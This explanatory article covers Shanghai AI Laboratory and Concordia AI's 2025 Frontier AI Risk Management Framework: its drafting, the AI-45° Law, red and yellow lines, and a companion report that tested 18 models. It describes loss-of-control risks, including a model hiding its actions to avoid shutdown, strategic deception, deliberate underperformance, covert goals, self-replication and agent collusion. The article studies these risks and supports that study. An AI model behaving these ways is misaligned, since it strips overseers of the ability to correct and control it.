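# Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework: how it was drafted, received and revised

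## Frontier safety policies, and the two organisations behind the framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline for organisations that build general-purpose AI models. It covers severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or copying itself beyond its developers' control. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, published version 1.0 in July 2025, around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about the conference, describes the organisation's own co-authored work as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models. The similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework is a separate document by TC260, China's national technical committee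 for cybersecurity standards.

AI companies in the United States and Britain had been publishing frontier safety policies since 2023, and Concordia AI notes that the framework resembles them.

### General-purpose models and frontier safety policies

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program. The model behind a chatbot can write code, translate contracts and answer chemistry questions, and a company can use the same model in a customer-service line or a programming tool. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper with some authors from Concordia AI, uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies that signed a set of international commitments in 2024 (discussed below) used a narrower definition, under which a frontier model must also match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced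 models. Under that definition, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may no longer be there two years later.

These models are also hard to manage because their abilities are so broad. Developers train a model on a great deal of text and code rather than choosing its abilities one by one, so a model that gets better at writing software may also get better at finding security holes in it. In a text on that year's UK AI safety summit, Anthropic (2023), the American company that makes the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. AI developers can't read a model's abilities off a design, as a car maker can, so they have to test the model during or after training and decide what to do about the results.

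A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The usual method is to work backwards from the harm. As Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained for Google DeepMind in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, the developer studies how a model could cause severe harm in some field, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in it. That minimum is the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's website, compares such thresholds to the number of hot days that make a heatwave, since both mark a chosen point on a continuous scale beyond which extra precautions become necessary. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage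 in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Suppose, for example, that a company fears its next model could break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. It builds twenty simulated networks, and its security staff judge that a model able to get into fifteen of them would be a serious danger in criminal hands, so the threshold is fifteen. The company tests the model at intervals during training and expects the score to rise by at most four networks between tests. It therefore sets an alarm at eleven. If that expectation holds, a model that scores ten on one test will score at most fourteen on the next, so the alarm will go off before the model reaches the threshold. With the alarm at twelve, a model could score eleven without setting it off and reach fifteen by the next test.

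Now the model scores twelve, so the company starts the work it promised beforehand: filters that block hacking requests, access for vetted customers only, and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could copy to obtain the model). If the score reaches fifteen and hired attackers can still get past the filters, the company holds back the release. Under a stricter policy, it would also stop training.

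This example takes for granted most of what makes real policies difficult. Someone had to decide that fifteen simulated networks indicate a real danger, and that four is the most a model can gain between tests. The score also depends on how well the testers bring out everything the model can do, a process specialists call "elicitation". If they give the model poor tools or too few attempts, it will look weaker than it is, and the alarm may not go off.

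Policies vary on all of this. METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, which is a gap because a threshold offers no protection if tests cannot detect that a model has reached it. The policies agree more on which dangers to cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often, while self-replication, mass persuasion and deception of the developer appear in only some.

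### From the first company policies to Seoul

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, with a series of safety levels loosely modelled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological material. The company hoped that other laboratories would adopt the approach as a standard, so that firms would have to solve the safety problems before building stronger models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, which it described as exploratory and planned to implement fully by early 2025.

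All of these first texts have since been replaced. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a revision of its framework in September 2025 and has since added another, dated April 2026, to the same page.

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Sixteen companies agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, as three companies had already done by choice, before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

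AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text, which contains eight numbered commitments. The first five follow the logic of the invented example. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks across its life, including before they deploy it, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, giving examples and explaining how they chose them. They also promise to say how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model meets or exceeds one. If no safeguard is good enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They promise to keep improving their ability to do this. The remaining commitments concern accountability inside the company and openness towards outsiders, including governments. A company should take advice on its thresholds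 from "trusted actors", which may include the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

The commitments are voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds and tests, so a firm could satisfy most of the wording with a weak policy. But a signatory that publishes no policy would visibly break its word.

Zhipu.ai, a developer of large language models that now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments in May 2024. On 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that the UK government had added the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai to its list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. The list on the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last changed the same day.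 Two of the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, did not sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the American non-profit's assessment of AI companies.

Sources disagree on whether the Chinese signatories kept their promise to publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with publishing a safety framework, which the company was still putting into practice. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, listed all three Chinese companies among those that had yet to publish one at the end of that year. The two organisations may disagree about what qualifies. METR also excludes IBM's summary of its existing governance practices, saying that it is not a framework for severe risks.

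Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments in either round, so it had not promised there to publish anything. Being a research institute would not necessarily have excluded it, since the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute was among the first sixteen signatories. By METR's count, no Chinese signatory had published a safety framework when the laboratory and Concordia AI published theirs in July 2025.

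### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory began as a city project. Gong Zheng, then Shanghai's acting mayor, unveiled it in July 2020 at the World AI Conference, in a ceremony where investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan were also signed (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, China Daily). The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute", a Chinese category of state-backed bodies that do advanced research outside the ordinary university system. *Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, counts such laboratories among the country's frontrunners in building advanced AI, a role that big technology companies fill in the United States. It also sees them as increasingly active in governance. Zhou Bowen became the laboratory's director in 2024 after a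 career in industry, at IBM's Watson Group and then at the online retailer JD.com.

The laboratory also develops AI models itself. In January 2024 it released InternLM2, a large language model, with the AI company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University, according to Liu (2024), in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*. It also builds tests of other developers' models, including the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. Its researchers know first-hand what a training run involves and what a test can measure, but the framework they drafted sets rules for a class of developers that includes their employer.

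### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded and runs, does not build models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call it a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so "independent" is the organisation's own description. It does research, gives advice, publishes regular reports on AI safety in China, many of them in English, and brings Chinese and foreign specialists together. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety policy, and about the framework itself, comes through Concordia AI, which is a reason to look for outside accounts of the framework where they exist.

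Concordia AI attended the Seoul summit as one of ten invited academic and civil society bodies, not as a signatory. In his remarks to the ministers there, Tse asked for international agreement on red lines, meaning risks that the world would treat as intolerable (Concordia AI, 2024). He also wanted continuous testing for early warning indicators, to show when a model anywhere was approaching a red line, and agreed responses for when one crossed a threshold. He cited government-funded laboratories as evidence that such testing was already under way in China, and a note to the published remarks gives Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench as an example. Fourteen months later, the two organisations published a framework built on red lines and early warning indicators.

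### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference, held every year in Shanghai, is China's flagship AI event and is both a trade fair and a diplomatic meeting. The 2025 edition, the eighth by Fudan University's count, had boxing robots and start-ups pitching to investors. Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranked official in the country, gave the opening speech on 26 July. He had also attended in 2024, and Concordia AI notes that nobody of such high rank had come before then. Ministers met delegations from more than thirty countries and international organisations on the sidelines.

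A document released in this setting reaches officials who would not see a technical paper. The laboratory helped organise the plenary session where Zhou presented its safety projects, including the framework, and where a vice minister of science and technology also spoke. At another plenary, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, cited the laboratory's general principle on safety as a leading Chinese example.

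This attention, and perhaps sympathy, falls well short of adoption. The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with thirteen proposals. Concordia AI judged the plan's practical effect uncertain because it came out under the conference's name and not directly from the central government. The framework had less backing than the plan, as it carried the names of one laboratory and one social enterprise.

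## From a 2024 proposal to the July 2025 release

The safety principle that the planning official praised in July 2025 was a year old. Zhou Bowen had presented it at the previous World AI Conference, where he gave the closing remarks at a forum that Concordia AI hosted on 5 July 2024. He called it the "45-degree law" and argued that developers should advance AI's capabilities and safety together. In its summary of the forum, Concordia AI (2024) reports that Zhou warned of three dangers as the technology approaches what he called "SuperAI": harm to society as a whole, malicious use, and loss of control.

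Over the next twelve months, the laboratory and Concordia AI combined this idea with red lines that an international group of scientists had drawn up and with methods from the safety policies of American and British developers. Only part of this process is public.

### The AI-45° Law

Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, gave the same forum a simple version of the law, in which capability and safety should advance at a ratio of about 1:1. Other speakers proposed shares of research effort. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, wanted a tenth of AI research and development to go to safety, and Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a third. An auditor could check either share against a company's accounts, but it is much harder to check whether a model's safety has grown as fast as its abilities.

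Zhou, Wang and two colleagues put the idea in writing on 24 December 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They begin by criticising developers for treating safety as repair work, in which they build a model, look for weaknesses and patch the ones they find. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, finds some weaknesses and misses others. People can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and safety filters added at the end often make a model less useful. They call the result "crippled AI", meaning systems whose capabilities have grown much faster than their safety. They cite other researchers for this lag and do not measure it themselves.

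As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line marks the ideal, where both improve at the same rate. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation, since they think AI developers are currently far from following it. They also allow some departure from the line but don't specify how much.

Suppose that both axes run from 0 to 100. A model that scores 40 for capability and 40 for safety is on the line. Its successor scores 60 for capability and 45 for safety, which puts it 15 points below the line. If the next version gains ten points on each axis, it will have improved at the recommended rate but will still be 15 points below the line. Yang and colleagues believe that safety is already far behind. If so, it would have to improve faster than capability for a while before a 1:1 ratio made sense.

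A harder problem is that Yang and colleagues give no unit for safety or capability when they state the law, and a 45-degree line is meaningful only if a point of one is worth as much as a point of the other. One crude measure of safety is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent is a gain of nine points, but it also cuts the number of dangerous answers to a tenth. Developers who measured the improvement in these two ways would put the same model in different places on the chart. Until somebody defines the scales, no developer can use the law to find out whether a model is on the line.

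Yang and colleagues mark a region at the lower right of the chart, where capability exceeds safety by so much that the consequences could be catastrophic and irreversible, and call its boundary a red line. An earlier yellow line serves as a warning. Models whose capabilities stay below the yellow line need only basic testing, while models beyond it need stricter proof of safety. Yang and colleagues present this as an extension of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which also requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

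The chart and the text are not quite consistent about where a model stands, though. On the chart, danger depends on the gap between capability and safety, but the text's description of the yellow line mentions only capability. A very capable model with excellent safeguards would therefore be past the yellow line in the text but could still be on the 45-degree line in the chart. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to use capability to determine how closely a developer must examine a model, and safeguards to determine what the developer may then do with it. Anthropic's policy works roughly this way.

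The rest of the paper is about how to build safer systems. Yang and colleagues borrow three steps from the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies cause and effect. On the lowest step, developers train a model on examples of good answers or remove dangerous knowledge from it. On the middle step, people can inspect a model's reasoning and intervene in it. On the highest step, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Yang and colleagues also grade trustworthiness in five levels, from reliable perception to reliable collaboration. They put most language models of the time on the lowest level and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, on the second.

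The law also fits official language in China, so officials could praise it without departing from government policy. In September 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* listed equal emphasis on development and security among its principles. Li Qiang asked the 2025 conference how to balance development and security, in a speech that TRT World covered. A call for balance doesn't specify which should give way when the two conflict, whereas the law gives a developer whose safety work has fallen behind a reason to slow down.

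### The scientists' red lines

Yang and colleagues took the red lines on the laboratory's chart from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that senior computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have led since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants named five things AI systems should never do: copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and deceive their makers.

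Most of these reappear in the framework. Concordia AI lists seven areas in which version 1.0 sets red lines and early warning indicators. Cyber offence and strategic deception directly match two of the scientists' red lines. Their line on copying and self-improvement is split into two areas, self-replication and uncontrolled autonomous AI research. Their line on weapons corresponds to biological and chemical risks, with no separate area for nuclear weapons. Power-seeking has no area of its own, although a model that deceives its developers or copies itself to other machines might well be seeking power. The other two areas, persuasion and manipulation, and collusion between AI systems, are not on the scientists' list.

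Both future partners were publicly discussing these ideas by the summer of 2024. Brian Tse had asked ministers in Seoul for red lines and early warning indicators that May. In July, at a forum held by Tse's organisation, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio called for risk thresholds and early warning mechanisms. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Ya-Qin both argued for red lines. Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, described a benchmark that his institute had built partly to check models against red lines.

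Speakers at the same forum gave reasons for caution about the tests on which any such line depends. Qiao Yu, who led the laboratory's work on evaluating large models, said that researchers still had a limited understanding of the risks and asked for more rigorous methods. His colleague Shao Jing joined a panel, moderated by Duan Yawen of Concordia AI, whose members agreed that existing techniques could not ensure the safety of AI models. A year later, Shao was one of the researchers who tested models against the framework.

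### Who wrote version 1.0

Both organisations put their names to the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the long technical report that accompanied it, describes tests of 18 models for the dangers the framework covers. Chen, Ren and colleagues ask readers to credit the framework to both partners but the report to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xiaoyang Chen is listed first among the report's 36 authors, who include Zhou and Shao.

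Chen and colleagues thank Concordia AI for its partnership on the framework and for running the biological and chemical evaluations. Concordia AI also says that its technical staff contributed to the report. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an outside analysis published by AI Frontiers, credits Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with both the framework and the report, which is right for the framework but somewhat overstates Concordia AI's role in the report.

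Chen and colleagues tested models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none from the laboratory, which also develops models. The laboratory thus avoided judging its own work, but the report gives no example of a developer applying the framework to its own model.

The framework's ideas are easier to trace than its wording. Its pairing of yellow and red lines came from the AI-45° Law, which Chen and colleagues name as their guide. The framework also kept Zhou's three dangers from 2024. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a web page for the laboratory's work on these risks, lists misuse, loss of control and systemic risks as three of the framework's four categories. The fourth is accidents, such as a model's misjudgement or an operator's mistake in a power grid or other critical system.

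The law did not easily cover all of this. A chart of capability against safety shows one model at a time, but in collusion the danger comes from several AI agents working together. Chen and colleagues concede that they can't assess this danger only from the relation between a model's capability and its risk. They still tested groups of agents that cooperated to commit fraud, but did not assign the result a risk zone.

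Company policies were another source. Yang and colleagues had already cited Anthropic's, and Chen and colleagues refer to publications by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when they introduce the idea of frontier risk. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory's work builds on global best practices.

The framework's structure also draws partly on ordinary risk management. Version 1.0 has parts on risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Identification, analysis and evaluation are the three stages of risk assessment in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. Thresholds have their own part, as one would expect in a document modelled on the policies of AI companies.

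Five months earlier, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, had proposed the same combination in a separate framework with nearly the same name. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), they argue that AI companies' safety policies often lack the rigour of other high-risk industries, and they bring in established practice on identifying, analysing and treating risks. Readers who search for one framework will often find the other.

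The partners have given no detailed public account of the drafting. When they announced version 1.0, they did not say when work on it began, which of them wrote which parts, or how they settled disagreements, and they named no companies or officials who had commented on a draft. These omissions matter most for the thresholds, because readers have to rely on the finished text's reasons for where each red line sits, without knowing what alternatives the drafters considered or who objected.

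### July 2025

Chen and colleagues stopped testing on 10 July 2025. The newest model they included was the 28 May version of DeepSeek's R1. They posted their report on arXiv on 22 July and replaced it with a revised version on 26 July, the day the World AI Conference opened.

The exact release date of the framework itself is harder to establish. Concordia AI lists it among the reports released at the conference, and AI Frontiers places its publication at the same time. But Chen and colleagues built their study on version 1.0, so the partners must have settled the framework's main ideas, at least in outline, before testing ended. The tests may also have influenced the final wording, and neither partner has published anything about the release that rules this out.

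Zhou announced the framework on 26 July in his keynote at the Scientific Frontiers plenary, which was mostly about advanced AI and its uses in science. He returned to his theme of 2024 and proposed a five-step scale of AI ability, with a safety standard for each step. A system at the fourth step, which he called "Architect", would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields. Zhou thought such a system should be able to reflect on itself and evolve in ways that keep it safe.

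He then introduced SafeWork, the laboratory's collection of four safety projects, including the framework. The laboratory labels the framework and its accompanying test reports SafeWork-F1. SafeWork-V1 applies formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, to code written by AI agents. SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training models that reason safely about both text and images. SafeWork-R1 is a model of that kind, which the laboratory trained with rewards for safe behaviour. Its developers claim that it learned to reflect on the safety of its own answers.

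Only SafeWork-F1 contains guidance for other developers. The other three are tools and models, and they relate more to the ladder in the 2024 paper than to its red and yellow lines. SafeWork-R1 comes closest to a test of the AI-45° Law. Its developers scored the model for safety and capability at successive stages of training, plotted the scores, and concluded that the two can improve together. They had to choose how to measure each one, which the original paper had left open. Their result is encouraging, but it depends on that choice, since a model can do well on a safety benchmark and still behave dangerously in situations the benchmark leaves out.

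Several other documents on AI safety came out in Shanghai in the same week, some with very similar names.

| Document | Who issued it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, version 1.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Guideline for developers on severe risks |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests of 18 models |
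| Shanghai Consensus | Scientists and other experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Statement calling for red lines and safety research |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | The World AI Conference | Proposals for cooperation between countries |
| China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CAICT and partner institutions | Voluntary promises by Chinese companies |

The Action Plan is mainly about international cooperation. Concordia AI highlights its safety provisions, which include shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise mutually, a global system for exchanging information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The plan also supports a central role for the United Nations. It sets out aspirations for the whole field, while the framework is about a developer's decisions on a particular model. Li Qiang separately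 proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai, but Concordia AI found too few public details to judge its likely effect.

The Shanghai Consensus is much closer to the framework in substance. It came from the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held from 22 to 25 July. The signatories warned that advanced systems might deceive people and escape human control. They asked developers to provide assurance that their most advanced models were safe, governments to commit to verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, and funders to invest in AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI noticed a change of tone from the earlier meetings, whose statements had placed most of the risks in the future. The signatories now wrote that some systems already showed the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' controls.

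Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, signed the statement, as did Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Brian Tse and research scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because the framework and the Consensus share some supporters, the scientists' agreement on red lines isn't an independent endorsement of the framework. It does show that prominent researchers in several countries shared the partners' main concerns. The scientists wanted red lines that apply to everyone and that others can verify, whereas a developer that adopts the framework applies its red lines to its own models.

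### Was it China's first?

Concordia AI's claim that version 1.0 was China's first framework of its kind depends on two qualifications, "comprehensive" and "severe risks".

TC260, the national standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024, ten months before the laboratory released its own framework. The TC260 framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, and pairs each group with technical countermeasures. It has separate guidelines for algorithm developers, AI service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. It is comprehensive by most ordinary standards, but it covers AI as a whole, with severe risks as one concern among many, and its table of contents has no chapter on thresholds at which a developer should stop.

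In December 2024, CAICT published *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report"), which offered companies a four-part scheme of overall governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response. This is close to the general process that the laboratory and Concordia AI later used, but the scheme is for the AI industry in general, and setting thresholds is not one of its four parts. The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed by then were also broader and vaguer than the framework.

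The qualified claim is better supported. AI Frontiers and METR both report that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had kept its promise to publish a safety framework. A Chinese company could still have had an unpublished internal policy, which neither would have counted. But none of the earlier candidates among public Chinese documents focuses on severe risks and also sets thresholds and a response for when a model reaches one.

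Sources differ on what kind of document the framework is. AI Frontiers calls it the laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy", which would put it in the same class as the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Concordia AI describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. If Anthropic ignores its policy, outsiders can accuse the company of breaking its word, but a guideline for a whole class of developers creates no such promise until one of them adopts it. Version 1.0 may well be the first published Chinese guideline of its kind, but that doesn't make it the first Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's policy.

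## What version 1.0 tells developers to do

Version 1.0 has six stages, which the laboratory's *Publications* page lists as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer that chooses to adopt the guideline works out what could go wrong, sets limits on acceptable risk, tests its model, compares the results with those limits, acts on what it finds, and puts people in charge of the whole process.

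The companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and a 2026 guide by Tse and colleagues also show how the stages work. The guide explains the same six stages to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It complements version 2.0 of the framework, so it is better evidence for the purpose of each stage than for the details of what version 1.0 requires.

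### Identifying the risks

In the first stage, a developer looks for ways its model could cause severe harm. Tse and colleagues mention two established methods. In threat modelling, the developer works out who might do what with the model. The developer can also check the model against a risk taxonomy, a ready-made list of dangers, and the framework supplies one with four categories.

AI45Lab defines each category of risk by its threat source, or what initiates the harm. Misuse comes from outsiders who deliberately use the model to hurt people. Loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control, and includes both gradual loss of human oversight and active resistance to operators. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure, where one failure can cause others. Systemic risks arise when people use general-purpose AI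 widely and existing social, economic and legal arrangements don't fit it, even if no single model is especially dangerous.

A company might use a model to help run a power grid. If a criminal uses the same model to break into the grid's control system, that is misuse. If the model hides what it is doing so that the engineers won't switch it off, that is loss of control. If it misreads a sensor, an engineer trusts the reading and this causes a blackout, that is an accident. If every grid in the region relies on the same two models and the regulator has no rules for them, the risk is systemic.

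Chen and colleagues tested models in seven areas, which cover only three of the four categories. Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion belong under misuse because they all involve a malicious user. Strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research fit under loss of control because they concern the model's own conduct. The researchers put collusion between AI agents under systemic risk.

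None of the seven areas covers accidents, which may be the hardest category to study in a laboratory because they depend so much on the particular plant, its staff and its back-up systems. A company that sells models to hospitals or power stations would therefore have to design its own accident tests.

### Red lines, yellow lines and threat scenarios

At the threshold stage, a developer sets red lines, which are outcomes it will not tolerate, and yellow lines, which are signs that a model is approaching a red line. Tse and colleagues expect developers to use these thresholds to make decisions such as whether to release a model, who gets access to it and which safeguards it needs.

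The partners connect red lines to yellow lines through E-T-C analysis, short for deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The environment is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the systems it depends on, the regulations that apply and the oversight available. The threat source is the person or thing that causes the harm. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. A developer starts from a red line and looks for combinations of the three that could lead to it. Each plausible combination is a threat scenario, which Chen and colleagues treat as a yellow line.

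Suppose the red line is a cyberattack that cuts off power to a large city. Chen and colleagues describe several environments for such an attack, including a criminal's anonymous servers, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and a state's secret facility. Their threat sources include attackers who want to hit many targets cheaply, experts who break into one well-defended target, and state-sponsored groups. The capabilities they list are knowledge of computer security and general skills such as coding and using software tools.

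A petty criminal with a model that can only explain well-known weaknesses probably couldn't cause the blackout. A state-sponsored group with the same model would be more dangerous, though it might not need the model's help. If the criminal had a model that could carry out a whole intrusion by itself, he could attempt what used to take a team of experts, even without much skill. Developers should worry most about this last scenario, because the model makes the biggest difference there.

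This method has an advantage over a threshold based only on capability because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a change of environment can greatly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same. A developer could therefore decide that a model good at hacking is acceptable for fifty vetted security firms but not for the general public.

The tests in the companion report make little use of this. For one cyber test, Chen and colleagues used capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the models a simulated computer with hacking tools and internet access, and assumed a partly skilled attacker who uses the model against known weaknesses. The environment and the threat source are the same for every model, so only capability varies. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't show how much safer a model would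 be if only vetted customers could use it, or how much more dangerous if a state-sponsored group used it.

### Testing a model and assigning a zone

The next two stages, risk analysis and risk evaluation, are easy to confuse because AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model. In ordinary risk management, testing is part of risk analysis, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk evaluation comes afterwards and means comparing those estimates with the thresholds.

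The analysis requires a developer to produce evidence about its model in each area of risk. AI45Lab lists scales of severity and likelihood among the framework's main features. Tse and colleagues divide the analysis into work before development, before deployment and after deployment. The companion report covers only part of this analysis because all the models in it were already available.

Chen and colleagues gave each model a capability score and, in each area, a safety score. The AI-45° Law had left both scales undefined, so this was a step forward. The capability score combines benchmarks of general abilities, such as coding and mathematics, with specialised tests for the area in question, and each group counts for half. Before averaging, the researchers rescale every benchmark by this formula:

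rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The weakest model in the group therefore gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, the middle one gets 0.5. If a fourth model that scores 100 is added, the model that scored 60 drops to 0.33, though it hasn't changed. The scores are good for ranking models tested together, but they can't show whether a developer's safety work has kept pace with its models over several years, which is what the law is about.

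At the evaluation stage, the developer compares the results with the red and yellow lines and puts the model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use while the developer keeps monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. When Chen and colleagues applied these rules, none of the 18 models crossed a red line.

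| Area | What the tests looked for | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Success in hacking contests and in attacks without human help | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, help with laboratory procedures, refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow possible for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changes of opinion in people and in other models | Most yellow |
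| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secret pursuit of a different objective during development | All green |
| Self-replication | Unsupervised copying to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by groups of AI agents | None |

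Chen and colleagues define the AI research test as one for models that appear to share their developers' objective while secretly working towards another. An honest model could pass it and still do research faster than anyone could check. A green result is therefore no evidence against the danger suggested by the area's name, that models will speed up AI development until people can no longer supervise it.

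The claim that no model crossed a red line also needs some care, because Chen and colleagues describe red lines in two ways. They define them as unacceptable outcomes in their introduction but call them intolerable thresholds in their abstract. If a red line is an outcome, such as a blackout, a laboratory test can't show that a model has crossed it, only that the model has the abilities someone would need to cause the outcome. If a red line is a threshold, it needs a figure, or at least a description of the test result that would count as crossing it. The three figures the researchers recommend for biological and chemical thresholds are all yellow lines, which serve as warnings. In that area at least, they give no figure for the point at which a developer has to stop.

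### Mitigation and governance

At the mitigation stage, a developer chooses and builds the safeguards required for the zone. Tse and colleagues divide this work into the periods before development, during development, at deployment and after deployment. They note that many of the protocols in version 2.0 depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a release. "Controlled deployment" in version 1.0 seems to require the same abilities, which is difficult for a model that anyone can download, as 13 of the 18 tested models were.

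The governance stage covers who carries out this work and who checks it. The 2026 guide divides it into two parts, one on governance inside the company and the other on transparency and oversight by society. A developer therefore has to decide which of its staff can delay a launch because of a bad test result and what it will tell outsiders about the tests. AI45Lab also recommends that developers repeat their assessments periodically after launch and keep a separate version of each, so that others can see what has changed.

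### Persuasion and manipulation from start to finish

Persuasion and manipulation is a good area for following the whole process, because most models reached the yellow zone there and the companion report includes a large experiment with people.

Chen and colleagues are concerned about large shifts in public attitudes on important subjects, especially if AI models cause them through deception or coercion. They fear that such shifts could undermine informed decision-making and spread misinformation. The environment in their E-T-C analysis is a conversation between a person and a model, such as in a political debate, a marketing campaign or social advocacy. The threat source is someone who instructs the model to manipulate people, or who uses a persuasive model for sensitive political or commercial purposes. The capabilities include reasoning, fluent language, empathy, flattery and the ability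 to write like a human. For example, a campaign group might offer the public a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser but instruct it to turn people against nuclear power.

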